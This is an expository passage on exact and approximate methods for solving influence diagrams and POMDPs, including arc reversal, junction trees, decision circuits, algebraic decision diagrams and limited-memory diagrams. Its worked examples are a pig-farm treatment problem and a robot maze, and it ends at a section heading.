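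For the pig farm, the solver first removes Health 3, so that Price depends on Health 2 and Treat 2. It cannot remove Treat 2 yet because the farmer does not know Health 2. It reverses the arrow from Health 2 to Test 2, which leaves Price as the only child of Health 2, and removes Health 2. It then reverses the arrows from Health 1 to Test 1 and Test 2, in that order, and removes Health 1. Price now depends only on tests and treatments. The solver adds the cost of the second injection to Price and removes Treat 2, then Test 2. It adds the cost of the first injection and removes Treat 1, then Test 1. This leaves Price with the single value 765.47.

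The order of the reversals matters. After the solver removes Health 2, an arrow runs from Health 1 to Test 2, and a longer path runs from Health 1 through Test 1 and Treat 1 to Test 2. The solver must break the longer path by reversing the arrow from Health 1 to Test 1 before it can reverse the arrow from Health 1 to Test 2. Variable elimination avoids the reversals because it does not need to keep a valid diagram after each step.

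Shachter's original algorithm allowed only one utility node. According to Hansen, Tatman and Shachter noticed that this made it much slower on MDPs than value iteration, the standard method for solving an MDP one stage at a time. Suppose the farmer could see the pig's health and had eleven monthly treatment decisions. With one utility node for the total, the table left after removing the last decision would have 2,048 rows, one for each combination of health state and ten earlier treatments. If each month's cost has its own node, the solver can leave the earlier costs out of the calculation, and the table has two rows. Tatman and Shachter therefore allowed several utility nodes, which the solver adds together as late as possible. They showed that their algorithm performs the same steps as value iteration on an MDP.

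### The growth of the policy table

Separate utility nodes do not solve the problem when the state is hidden. The solver must remove all hidden variables before it can remove the last decision, and this produces a table that links all the tests and treatments. For the pig farm, the policy for the kth decision has 2^(2k − 1) rows, so each extra month quadruples the number of rows. Deleting information arcs rarely helps, because every unreliable test usually gives some information about the present state. Tatman concluded in his dissertation that the method was impractical for almost any reasonable POMDP.

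Hansen illustrates the problem with a robot in a maze of 23 cells. The robot starts in a random cell other than the goal and has ten moves to reach it. At each step it detects which neighbouring cells are walls, but several cells can look the same. It then tries to move in one of four directions and succeeds with probability 0.89. With 13 possible observations and four actions at each step, there are 52¹⁰ possible histories, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Value iteration over beliefs solved the whole problem in less than a second, whereas traditional variable elimination failed to solve even the last decision after many hours.

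### Choosing by belief instead of history

Value iteration for POMDPs finds the best choice for every possible belief, whatever history led to it. For the pig's last decision, it needs only the two lines 860 − 490b and 830 − 280b, and the best choice at each belief is the one with the higher line. These two lines can replace the eight-row table. With twelve monthly decisions, they would replace a table of more than eight million rows, because the lines for the last decision don't depend on the length of the history.

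To go back a month, the solver combines each option in month 1 with each policy for month 2. Let b now be the probability that the pig is ill in month 1, after the first test. The farmer has two options now and four policies for next month (always treat, never treat, treat only after a positive test, or treat only after a negative one). This gives eight plans, each with an expected utility that is a straight line in b. Only three of them are best at some belief:

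| Plan | Expected utility | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now, treat next month only after a positive test | 788.4 − 240.1b | Below 0.33 |
| Leave now, treat next month whatever the test | 774 − 196b | Between 0.33 and 0.86 |
| Treat now and again next month | 702 − 112b | Above 0.86 |

The table shows why the farmer never treats in month 1. He would need to be at least 86% sure the pig was ill, but a positive test makes him only 47% sure. The table also applies to pigs with a different initial risk. A pig from the outbreak farm in the previous section starts with a risk of 0.55, and a positive test raises it to 0.91, so the farmer should treat it immediately.

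Discarding the other five plans is called pruning. With two states, a modeller can prune by drawing the lines and keeping those on the upper edge. With more states, the solver uses a linear program to look for a belief at which a plan beats all the others, and discards the plan if there is none. With many possible observations, the number of combinations soon becomes very large. *Incremental Pruning*, a paper from 1997, studies a method that adds one observation at a time and prunes after each addition. *Incremental Pruning* (2013) reports that this method solved problems that the earlier witness algorithm could not solve in a reasonable time.

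Hansen brings this approach into variable elimination, so that it works on any influence diagram with perfect recall. His algorithm can remove a decision while some hidden variables remain. It then stores the value as a set of linear functions of the belief about those variables, with a separate set for each relevant piece of history. The solver must remove everything a decision affects before removing the decision, and it must remove the decision before anything the decision maker knew when making it.

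The solver also has to detect when an observation changes a belief. After it removes the pig's second treatment decision, the value depends on the belief about Health 2. Test 2 does not appear in any utility table, but it changes that belief, so the solver must update the value when removing Test 2. The solver uses d-separation to find such cases.

This flexibility is most useful when a problem doesn't fit the standard POMDP form. In a second version of the maze, a robot that bumps into a wall cannot move at the next step, so its next position depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. A modeller would have to reformulate this problem before using an ordinary POMDP solver, but Hansen's algorithm does so automatically. After it removes the last decision, its value table has 4² × 23² = 8,464 numbers, compared with 52¹⁰ for the traditional method.

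These results are promising but limited. The running time of less than a second is for value iteration on the original maze. For the second maze, Hansen compares table sizes but reports no running time. The number of linear functions can also grow extremely fast with the number of stages, although it stayed small in the original maze, at 123 for all ten stages. If the sets of functions grow too large, the algorithm can remove the remaining hidden variables and continue with histories, which are short near the beginning of the problem. Hansen suggests a simple rule for deciding when to switch but leaves its development to later work.

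A strategy based on beliefs is less convenient to follow, because the decision maker has to apply Bayes' rule after every observation. *Strategy Graphs for Influence Diagrams* (Hansen, Shi and Kastrantas, 2022) avoids this by storing the strategy as a graph whose arrows show what to do after each observation. In the paper's example, a farmer observes the condition of a wheat crop and the amount of mildew before choosing a dose of fungicide. The strategy has 16 branches as a tree, but merging identical parts leaves a graph with six nodes.

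### Searching forwards with bounds

Another way to avoid a huge table is to search forwards from the start and skip branches that cannot be part of the best strategy. Yuan and colleagues do this with branch-and-bound search. Their program follows one history at a time through a tree of observations and decisions. At each decision, it calculates an upper bound on each option's value. It explores the most promising option first and skips any other whose bound is no higher than the best exact value found so far.

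The program computes upper bounds by giving the decision maker extra information, which can never lower the maximum expected utility. It looks for a small set of variables that, if observed, would make the earlier history irrelevant, and adds information arcs from them to the decision. In a maze, these variables are the robot's coordinates. When the robot's position is known, the problem becomes an MDP, which is much easier to solve.

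On the pig farm, the program would assume that the farmer can see the pig's health in month 2. He would then leave a healthy pig alone and expect 860, or treat an ill one and expect 550. After a positive first test, the upper bounds are 695.9 for leaving the pig in month 1 and 670.6 for treating it. The search explores leaving first and finds that its actual value is 681.8. This is more than treating could achieve, so the search skips everything that follows a month 1 injection. After a negative first test, leaving is worth 782.6 and the upper bound for treating is 726.0, so the search skips treating here too. It never examines the last four rows of the eight-row table.

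Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two mazes. The robot had five actions, including staying still, and four unreliable wall sensors. They compared it with a junction-tree method, which works backwards on groups of variables, and with a search of the whole tree without bounds. The times for the first maze were:

| Decisions | Junction tree | Branch and bound | Search without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
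| 2 | 0.015 seconds | 0.125 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 3 | 0.64 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 60 seconds | 48 minutes |
| 5 | Out of memory | 33 minutes | More than 3 hours |

The junction tree was fastest on the small problems, where calculating bounds took more time than it saved. With four decisions, the junction tree needed more memory than the computer had, while branch and bound used only 24 megabytes.

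Branch and bound can also skip observations that have zero probability. When Yuan and colleagues made the sensors perfectly accurate, branch and bound solved the first maze with six decisions in 12 minutes. When they also made the robot's movements more predictable, it solved seven decisions in 37 minutes. The junction-tree method did not benefit from these changes because it calculates a choice for every history, including impossible ones.

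Bounds therefore make it possible to solve for a few more decisions exactly, but the time still grows quickly, partly because the strategy itself becomes so large. The best strategy for five decisions in the first maze, written as a tree, has more than 3.2 million nodes. Hansen's ten-move maze had a different layout and accurate sensors, so the times are not directly comparable. Even so, working with beliefs is probably better when many histories lead to similar beliefs, because a search tree treats each history separately.

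## Compiling for exact solution: junction trees, circuits and decision diagrams

Much of an exact solver's work does not depend on the numbers in the model. The arrows alone determine which of them are irrelevant, in what order the solver may remove the variables, and which tables it must multiply. If the vet revises the test's error rate, a solver that starts again from the diagram repeats all this work. A compiler does it once and stores the resulting sequence of calculations, so each new set of numbers needs only arithmetic. This makes little difference for one pig, but it matters for a program that advises hundreds of farms or has to answer within seconds.

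A junction tree stores the calculation as a tree of tables, and a decision circuit stores it as a network of individual arithmetic operations. An algebraic decision diagram stores each table as a graph of tests and merges cases with equal values.

### Building a strong junction tree

Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, a paper from 1994, group the variables into overlapping sets called cliques, so that the solver can work on one clique at a time. The compiler takes five steps:

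1. It drops the information arcs. The order of removal in step 3 will take account of what the decision maker knows and when.
2. It draws a line between any two nodes that have a common child, including a common utility node. It then deletes the utility nodes and ignores the direction of the remaining arrows.
3. It removes the variables one at a time, in the same backwards order as variable elimination. Before removing a variable, it links all of that variable's neighbours to each other.
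4. It notes each variable together with its neighbours at the moment of removal. The sets that do not lie inside a larger set are the cliques.
5. It joins the cliques into a tree with one clique as the root. If two cliques share a variable, every clique on the path between them must contain it too.

A junction tree is "strong" if the solver can work from the outer cliques to the root without breaking the time order. In each clique, this order must allow the solver to remove the variables that don't appear in the next clique towards the root before it removes those that the two cliques share.

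In the two-decision pig diagram, step 2 adds a line between Health 1 and Treat 1, the parents of Health 2, and another between Health 2 and Treat 2, the parents of Health 3. The three health variables stay hidden, so they go first. Removing Health 3 adds no lines because its neighbours already have a link. Removing Health 1 links Test 1 to Treat 1 and to Health 2. Removing Health 2 then adds five lines, which leave both tests and both treatments all linked to each other. The result is three cliques:

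| Clique | Variables | Entries in each table | What the compiler puts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Test 1, Treat 1, Test 2, Treat 2, Health 2 | 32 | Probabilities for Test 2, both injection costs |
| First month | Test 1, Treat 1, Health 1, Health 2 | 16 | Probabilities for Health 1, Test 1 and Health 2 |
| Sale | Treat 2, Health 2, Health 3 | 8 | Probabilities for Health 3, the sale price |

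The two smaller cliques both attach to the root. If the compiler had removed Health 2 before Health 1, the tree would have had two cliques of five variables, and 72 entries instead of 56.

### Passing tables to the root

Each clique has a probability table φ, the product of the probabilities placed there, and a utility table ψ, the sum of the utilities. The solver starts at the outer cliques. For each one, it calculates a pair of tables over the variables S that the clique shares with its neighbour nearer the root:

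φ_S = M φ

ψ_S = M (φ × ψ)

Here M removes the variables outside S, latest first, by summing over chance variables and maximizing over decisions. The solver then multiplies the neighbour's φ by φ_S and adds ψ_S/φ_S to its ψ. It divides by φ_S because ψ_S already includes the probabilities, and the solver will multiply by them again at the next clique.

In the sale clique, the solver removes Health 3. The probabilities sum to 1, and ψ_S contains the four expected prices from the previous section: 860 and 930 for a healthy pig without and with treatment, and 370 and 650 for an ill one. The first-month clique has no utilities, so it sends the root only probabilities:

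| Test 1 | Treat 1 | Pig ill in month 2 | Pig healthy in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Leave | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Positive | Treat | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| Negative | Leave | 0.180 | 0.650 |
| Negative | Treat | 0.091 | 0.739 |

At the root, suppose the first test was positive, the farmer left the pig alone, and the second test is positive too. The probability of this history with an ill pig is 0.090 × 0.8 = 0.072, and with a healthy pig it is 0.080 × 0.1 = 0.008. The two options are then worth

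leave: 0.072 × 370 + 0.008 × 860 = 33.52

treat: 0.072 × (650 − 100) + 0.008 × (930 − 100) = 46.24

so the farmer should treat. Dividing 46.24 by the probability of the history, 0.08, gives 578, the same value as in the table of eight histories. Once the solver has removed all the variables from the root, it has the maximum expected utility of 765.47.

The solver can reuse the stored tree when the next pig comes from the outbreak farm, with an initial risk of 0.55. It recalculates the eight probabilities from the first-month clique and repeats the work at the root, but keeps the tables from the sale clique. The expected utility falls to about 671.

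The solver reads the policy for each decision from the clique nearest the root that contains it. In the pig farm model, both policies come from the root clique. Jensen and colleagues' example has four decisions and 12 chance variables, and its nine cliques contain at most five variables each. If every variable had two values, the clique tables would have 112 entries in total, whereas a single table for all 16 variables would have 65,536. The compiled graph also shows that the second decision depends on only one earlier variable, so the decision maker can ignore the rest of the past when making it.

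The method does not always find the best tree. For the same nine cliques, Jensen and colleagues point out a slightly more efficient tree that their algorithm cannot construct. The mixed-integer programs in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) use a variant called a rooted junction tree.

### Treewidth and the price of time order

The width of a junction tree is the number of variables in its largest clique, minus one. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any junction tree for it. If every variable has s values, the largest table in a tree of width w has s^(w + 1) entries, so a small increase in width can make a calculation impossible.

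In a Bayesian network, the solver may remove the variables in any order. If the pig diagram were a Bayesian network, the solver could start with the tests, each of which is linked only to that month's health. No clique would then need more than three variables, however many months the model covered, and the treewidth would be 2.

When the model includes decisions, the solver has to eliminate the health variables first. They form a chain that touches every test and treatment, so by the time the solver reaches the last health variable, it is a neighbour of all the tests and treatments. The largest clique therefore has at least 2n + 1 variables, where n is the number of decisions. That makes five variables for two decisions and 25 for twelve, which requires a table with more than 33 million entries.

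Yuan and colleagues' junction-tree solver ran out of memory at the fourth decision in a maze, and they conclude that the method is typically infeasible for all but very small influence diagrams. This is fair when the state is hidden, but too pessimistic when the decision maker can see it. If the farmer could observe the pig's health directly, the variables would be ordered in time as Health 1, Treat 1, Health 2, Treat 2, Health 3. The cliques would be {Health 1, Treat 1, Health 2} and {Health 2, Treat 2, Health 3}, and each further month would add one clique of three variables. A strong junction tree therefore suits problems with few decisions, and longer problems in which each observation makes most of the past irrelevant.

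### Does fast inference need small treewidth?

If the treewidth of a Bayesian network stays below a fixed limit, the time to calculate a probability grows only linearly with the size of the network. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued that no algorithm could calculate probabilities quickly for arbitrary networks of large treewidth. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than 1.

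The proof turns a constraint problem into a Bayesian network. In a constraint problem, the task is to give each variable a value so that certain pairs of variables have only permitted combinations. The network has a random node for each variable and a true-or-false node for each constraint, which is true exactly when the pair's values are permitted. Further nodes combine the constraints, so that the final node has a probability above zero only if the problem has a solution. A single node with every constraint as a parent could have increased the treewidth enormously. Kwisthout and colleagues instead spread the combining nodes along a tree of cliques, which increases the treewidth by at most three. A fast algorithm for networks of large treewidth would therefore solve constraint problems of large treewidth quickly too, and Marx had already shown that this would contradict the ETH. If w is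 the treewidth and ‖B‖ the size of the network, the theorem rules out any running time of the form

f(graph) × ‖B‖^o(w / log w)

where f is any computable function and the "o" means that the exponent grows more slowly than w / log w.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the ETH is false. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c greater than 1. Kwisthout and colleagues' theorem is still valid, but it no longer rules out a fast algorithm because the ETH, which it assumes, is false. Fortnow adds that the consequences people drew from the ETH may still be true, but they now need another proof.

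The refutation does not make any junction tree faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

NP-hardness results for inference do not depend on the ETH. Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no algorithm can handle every network in polynomial time unless P = NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written a week after the first post, Fortnow lists P versus NP among the problems still open. The same limit applies to influence diagrams, because a diagram with no decisions, and a utility of 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility equal to the event's probability.

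Inference is NP-hard in general but easy on networks of small treewidth, so the hard cases must have large treewidth. Some families of large-treewidth networks could still be easy. Chandrasekaran et al. argue in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* that low treewidth is the only restriction on the graph that can guarantee fast inference. Their argument depends on a 1994 hypothesis about graphs and, according to Kwisthout and colleagues, on common assumptions from complexity theory. It also covers only the shape of the graph, so an algorithm may still run faster by exploiting zeros and repeated values in the tables.

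### Decision circuits

*Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits*, a 2007 paper by Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), introduced a compiled form that can use these numbers. A decision circuit has the model's probabilities and utilities at the bottom, along with a switch for every value of every variable. Each node above them adds, multiplies or takes the maximum of the nodes below it, and a single node at the top gives the answer. For the history with two positive tests, the circuit contains the calculation shown earlier, with products of probabilities and values, a sum for each treatment option, and a maximum that picks the larger of 33.52 and 46.24.

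An upward sweep calculates every node of the circuit once and produces two numbers: the probability of the evidence, and the best expected utility multiplied by that probability. To enter an observation, the user sets the switches for the variable's other values to 0. After a positive first test, for example, the probability is 0.17 and the product is 115.9, so the expected utility is 115.9/0.17, or 681.8. This works for any variable that the decisions cannot affect, including hidden ones. If the user enters the pig's true health in month 1, the expected utility is 590 for an ill pig and 788.4 for a healthy one. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 768.6, so a perfect diagnosis in month 1 would be worth only about 3 kroner more than the existing test.

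A second sweep, downwards, calculates how much the answer would change with each number at the bottom, starting with a derivative of 1 at the top. A sum passes its derivative to every node below it. A product passes each node below it the product's derivative multiplied by the values of the other nodes in the product. A maximum passes its derivative only to the option with the highest value. On the pig farm, the derivative for the price of a healthy pig is 0.719, the probability that the pig is healthy at the sale under the optimal strategy. An extra krone on that price would raise the expected utility by about 0.72 kroner, provided the best strategy stayed the same. One sweep gives all the derivatives, which can then be used for sensitivity analysis.

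The original circuits combined all the utilities into a single node. Shachter and Bhattacharjya (2012), in *Dynamic programming in influence diagrams with decision circuits*, a paper from 2010, added a branching operation for problems that split into independent parts with separate utilities. If the two parts have probabilities g₁ and g₂ and probability-weighted values v₁ and v₂, the combined node has

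probability = g₁g₂

value = v₁g₂ + g₁v₂

They counted the arcs in circuits with and without branching. The four-decision diagram is Jensen and colleagues' example.

| Diagram | Values per variable | Arcs without branching | Arcs with branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four decisions, four utility nodes | 2 | 1,668 | 512 |
| Four decisions, four utility nodes | 3 | 13,755 | 1,812 |
| Four decisions, four utility nodes | 4 | 64,576 | 4,664 |
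| Three decisions, one utility node | 2 | 138 | 138 |
| Three decisions, one utility node | 4 | 860 | 828 |
| Oil wildcatter | Mixed | 1,746 | 1,320 |

Separate utilities account for most of the gain, since branching barely helps the diagram with one utility node. Shachter and Bhattacharjya chose the elimination orders for the first two diagrams to suit the circuits without branching, so the table may understate the savings. The table gives circuit sizes rather than running times, but the time for a sweep is proportional to the size of the circuit.

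The compiler can save more work when a table contains zeros and ones. Suppose the pig farmer could choose whether to pay for each test, so that the result could be positive, negative or "not tested". The table for the result would have 12 entries, of which six would be 0 and two would be 1. If the modeller declares that these zeros and ones will never change, the compiler can delete every branch that a zero makes impossible and every multiplication by 1. The basic pig model has no probabilities of 0 or 1, so this step saves nothing there.

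Circuits are therefore most useful when someone will query the same model many times, and when the model has separate utilities or many impossible combinations. They still require the extra computation imposed by the time order, and their size can grow exponentially with the size of the largest clique, which Shachter and Bhattacharjya call the treewidth, without subtracting the usual one. With twelve monthly tests and treatments, the pig farm's circuit would have millions of nodes.

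### Algebraic decision diagrams

Junction trees and circuits cover the whole horizon, so they grow with each added month and cannot represent an infinite horizon. If every time slice is the same and the decision maker sees the state, the compiler can instead translate one slice, and the solver can reuse the result at each step.

An algebraic decision diagram represents a table as a graph of yes-or-no tests with a number at the end of each path. Every path tests the variables in the same order. The compiler merges identical parts of the graph and leaves out any test whose two answers lead to the same node.

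Suppose a farmer with three pigs can see which are ill. The herd has eight possible states, but its sale value depends only on how many pigs are ill: 3,000 kroner for none, 2,300 for one, 1,600 for two and 900 for three. A full tree needs seven tests and eight end values. A decision diagram that merges branches with the same number of ill pigs needs only six tests and four end values. For 20 pigs, the diagram has 210 tests and 21 end values, while the herd has more than a million possible states.

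SPUDD, a planning program from 1999, carries out value iteration directly on such diagrams. If V_k(s) is the best expected utility from state s with k steps to go, the calculation for one more step is

V_(k+1)(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′) ]

where R is the reward, a the action and γ the discount factor. The solver never lists the states. For each action, it takes the diagram for V_k and removes next month's variables one at a time, multiplying by the diagram for that variable's probabilities and summing over its two values. It then applies the discount and adds the reward. Finally, it combines the diagrams for all the actions by keeping the higher value in each case, and records which action gave it. After every operation it merges equal parts again.

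The diagram can stay small even when the pigs are not independent. Suppose the vet can give only one injection a month. One month before the sale, the farmer should treat an ill pig if there is one, and the herd is worth 2,580 kroner with no pigs ill, 2,270 with one, 1,780 with two and 1,290 with three. The diagram still needs only six tests.

RDDL templates can supply the diagrams for a single slice. Taitler and colleagues describe how pyRDDLGym can turn the rules for a grounded model's states and observations into extended algebraic decision diagrams, which can also contain symbolic variables and functions. Separate planning programs do the solving. In the pig-farm template, the rule for next month's health has five cases but only four different probabilities. The initial risk and the risk for a treated healthy pig are both 0.1, so those two cases can share an end value. If the modeller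 gives the third pig an initial risk of 0.3, its diagram needs a fifth end value. A junction tree would keep its shape after such a change, but a diagram with merged end values may need compiling again.

Merging does little to shrink the diagram when few cases have equal values. If illness lowered the prices of the three pigs by 700, 800 and 1,000 kroner, all eight states would have different values and the diagram would be as large as the full tree. Without the limit on injections, this problem would still be easy to solve one pig at a time, but a single diagram for the herd's total value cannot exploit that separation. The solver can merge nearly equal values, but this introduces a small error.

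A poor order of tests can also undo the savings. Suppose a farm with ten pigs earns a bonus only if every ill pig is in isolation. A diagram that tests each pig's health and then its isolation needs 20 tests. One that tests the health of all ten pigs before any isolation needs 2,046, because it needs a separate branch for each possible set of ill pigs.

Hidden states are harder still, because the value then depends on a belief, which can take infinitely many values. A solver can store each linear function of the belief as a diagram, but merging shrinks each diagram without reducing the number of functions. Algebraic decision diagrams are therefore best for problems with a visible state of many yes-or-no variables, a long or infinite horizon, and values that repeat across many states.

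## Limiting what each decision remembers

Under perfect recall, a policy needs a row for every possible history, so the tables for late decisions become very large. A limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID, avoids this by basing each decision only on the nodes with an arrow into it. If the pig farmer acts on the current month's test alone, each of his policies has only two rows, even in the twelfth month.

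Sometimes the decision maker has little information. Lauritzen and Nilsson, who introduced these diagrams in 2001, describe a breeder who keeps no records for individual pigs. They also note that members of a team often act without knowing everything their colleagues have seen or done. In other problems the decision maker could remember more, but the modeller limits what is remembered to make the calculation possible. The resulting strategy may then have a lower expected utility than the best one with perfect recall.

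The dynamic form, which van Gerven and Díez use, can also have an infinite horizon.

### The pig farmer without records

Suppose the farmer sees only the first test when he makes the first decision and only the second test when he makes the second. He has four possible policies each month: never treat, always treat, treat if the test is positive, or treat if it is negative. Over the two decisions, he therefore has 16 possible strategies.

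Take the strategy of never treating in month 1 and treating in month 2 only after a positive test. The pig is ill in month 2 with probability 0.27. An ill pig is then worth 370 kroner if the farmer leaves it and 550 if he treats it, after paying for the injection. A healthy pig is worth 860 or 830. The two test results contribute

positive: 0.27 × 0.8 × 550 + 0.73 × 0.1 × 830 = 179.39

negative: 0.27 × 0.2 × 370 + 0.73 × 0.9 × 860 = 585.00

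which add up to 764.39. The same calculation for the other strategies shows that this one is the best:

| Month 1 policy | Month 2: never | Month 2: always | Month 2: if positive | Month 2: if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 727.7 | 754.4 | 764.4 | 717.7 |
| Always | 691.4 | 690.8 | 709.0 | 673.2 |
| If positive | 730.8 | 748.9 | 761.5 | 718.2 |
| If negative | 688.3 | 696.3 | 711.9 | 672.7 |

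With perfect recall, the farmer could expect 765.47 kroner per pig. Forgetting the first test costs him 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 kroner of that, because he no longer treats the 9% of pigs that test positive and then negative.

The loss is also small in the original four-month problem, for which Lauritzen and Nilsson report these values:

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always treat | 586 |
| Treat at random | 644 |
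| Never treat | 669 |
| Treat whenever the current test is positive | 718 |
| Best with limited memory | 727 |
| Best with perfect recall | 729 |

The best limited-memory strategy leaves the pig alone in month 1 and after that treats it only if the current test is positive. Remembering earlier tests adds little because the test is fairly accurate and the pig's health can change every month. Memory would matter more if each observation were weak evidence but several together were convincing.

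Limited memory also means that evaluating a strategy takes little computation. Once the policies are fixed, the diagram works as a Bayesian network, and no clique for the pig farm needs more than three variables.

### Memory variables

A modeller can restore part of the memory by adding a chance node that carries a summary of the past forward. Van Gerven and Díez give the example of a patient who once had an allergic reaction to a drug. In a first-order model, no arrow can run from a reaction many steps ago to today's decision. But a variable for "has ever reacted" can pass its value from each step to the next. Its probability table contains only zeros and ones:

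| Had reacted before this step | Reacts in this step | Probability of "has ever reacted" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 0 |

On the pig farm, the same table works for the memory variable "has ever tested positive". With perfect recall, the farmer treats in month 2 if either test was positive. An arrow from the memory variable to the second decision lets him follow that strategy exactly, and the expected utility returns to 765.47.

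This variable is not enough for the four-month problem. The best strategy with perfect recall is to treat in month 2 only if both tests were positive, and in month 3 if the third test is positive or both earlier ones were. A farmer following it has to know how many earlier tests were positive, so the memory variable should be a count. With the count and the current test, he can reach 729.

The number of values grows quickly as a memory variable becomes more detailed. If a test can be positive, negative or not done, a variable that records the last three results has 27 values, and the policy needs a separate set of rows for each. Van Gerven and Díez know of no procedure for choosing memory variables, so they leave the modeller to choose them using knowledge of the problem. The modeller can try one, solve the model again and see whether the expected utility rises. If it doesn't, the variable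 may be useless, or the solver may have failed to find the strategy that uses it.

Jensen and Nielsen also suggest using limited memory as an approximation for choosing the next action when the decision maker will in fact remember everything. In their example, the last of four decisions can depend on 11 earlier variables. If each variable has ten values, the policy for that decision has 10¹¹ rows. If the decision maker remembers only one decision back, the policy depends on five variables and has 100,000 rows. The decision maker uses this smaller model only for the first choice, then builds a new one before the second that includes everything they actually remember. On the two-decision pig farm, this recovers the whole loss because the limited model leads to the right action in month 1 and the farmer can use both test results in month 2.

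### Improving one policy at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson's method for solving a LIMID is single policy updating. It works as follows:

1. Start with any strategy, usually one that chooses every option with equal probability.
2. Select one decision and keep all the other policies fixed.
3. For each state of the information at that decision, calculate the expected utility of each option and choose the best.
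4. Do the same for the next decision. After updating them all, start again, and stop when a whole round brings no improvement.

In the two-decision pig farm problem, treating at random has an expected utility of 716.1. Updating the second decision gives "treat if positive" and raises the expected utility to 736.7. Updating the first gives "never treat" and raises it to 764.4. Another round of updates changes nothing. In the four-month version, the expected utility rises from 644 to 667, 690 and finally 727.

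The expected utility never falls and there are finitely many deterministic strategies, so the process must stop. It stops at a local optimum, a strategy that no change to a single policy can improve. In the table of 16 strategies, 764.4 is the only value that is the highest in both its row and its column, so the method finds it from any starting point.

Starting with random choices helps because it gives every possible situation a nonzero probability. Suppose the second decision can also depend on whether the farmer treated the pig in month 1, and under the starting strategy he never does. The rows for a treated pig then have probability zero, so the solver may fill them with bad choices. When it returns to the first decision, those choices make early treatment look worse than it is.

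### When the result is the true optimum

For some diagrams, a single round of updates from a random start is guaranteed to find the best strategy. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a decision D extremal if

(utility nodes downstream of D) ⊥ (other decisions and their information) | D and its information

An extremal decision has a policy that is best whatever policies the other decisions use. The solver can find this policy, turn the decision into a chance node and look for another extremal decision. If it can continue until no decisions remain, the diagram is soluble and the resulting strategy is optimal. Every diagram with perfect recall is soluble.

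The limited-memory pig farm is not soluble. The first treatment affects the pig's health in month 2 and then its price, and the second test doesn't block this path, so the graph alone doesn't rule out that the best policy for month 2 depends on the policy for month 1. With the numbers in this example, "treat if positive" is the best policy for month 2 whatever the policy for month 1, since it gives the highest value in every row of the table.

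When a diagram is not soluble, a modeller can still calculate the most that a better strategy could gain. Lauritzen and Nilsson give each decision extra information, including the pig's true health in the previous month. The new diagram is soluble, and its optimum of 732 kroner is an upper limit for the original four-month problem. The strategy worth 727 kroner is therefore at most 5 kroner below the best one. The same approach gives an upper limit of 767.4 kroner for the two-decision version.

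### How the search gets stuck

Single policy updating can fail when two policies have to change together. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (Liu and Ihler, 2012) gives an example with two yes-or-no decisions. The payoff is 1 if both are "yes", 0.5 if both are "no", and 0 if they differ. If the second decision maker can see the first choice, they will copy it, so the first chooses "yes". If neither can see the other's choice, two "no" decisions are a local optimum, because changing either one alone lowers the payoff to 0.

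Starting with random choices doesn't always help. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, describe a fire station with three units. Sending a unit costs 1, and a success is worth 3.5 but requires all three. Sending all of them earns 0.5, and sending none earns 0. If each unit initially goes with probability 0.5, any two both go with probability 0.25, so sending the third gains only 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875 on average, less than its cost. The solver keeps that unit at the station, which makes sending the others even less worthwhile, and it ends up sending none.

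Mauá and colleagues compared single policy updating with the optimum on random problems with a chain of decisions. Most results were within 10% of the optimum. But with ten decisions and 20 values per variable, a quarter of the results were at least 10% below the optimum, and the worst errors in the experiment reached about 70%.

In *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Nilsson and Höhle (2005) tested single policy updating on a problem in which a robot has ten moves to reach a goal in a maze. The robot remembers nothing and chooses each move from its current readings of the four neighbouring cells. They used three goal positions and four kinds of robot, with accurate or unreliable sensors and movement. For each of the 12 combinations, they ran the method 500 times, updating the decisions in a random order each time.

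In the hardest maze, a perfectly accurate robot following one locally optimal strategy reached the goal only 45.5% of the time, although another strategy always succeeded. In the first maze, all the locally optimal strategies were nearly equally good.

They also compared three more systematic methods. One updates the decisions from last to first. Another, greedy search, always makes the single update that gives the largest improvement. The third is a form of simulated annealing, which gives inferior options some probability early on so that the search can leave a local optimum. The best option is six times as likely as any other in the first round, 12 times in the second and 18 times in the third. After that, the method chooses only the best option.

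| Method | Probability of reaching the goal, averaged over 12 problems |
|---|---|
| Best of 500 random-order runs | 0.914 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.906 |
| Last to first | 0.897 |
| Average random-order run | 0.876 |
| Greedy search | 0.859 |
| Worst of 500 random-order runs | 0.705 |

Updating from last to first took about a second, and annealing needed about 50% more computation. Annealing came within 1% of the best known value in 11 of the 12 problems. In the remaining problem, it reached 0.866, whereas a random-order run had found 0.934. Annealing is a good default for problems like these, but it does not guarantee the best value.

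### Why the exact problem is hard

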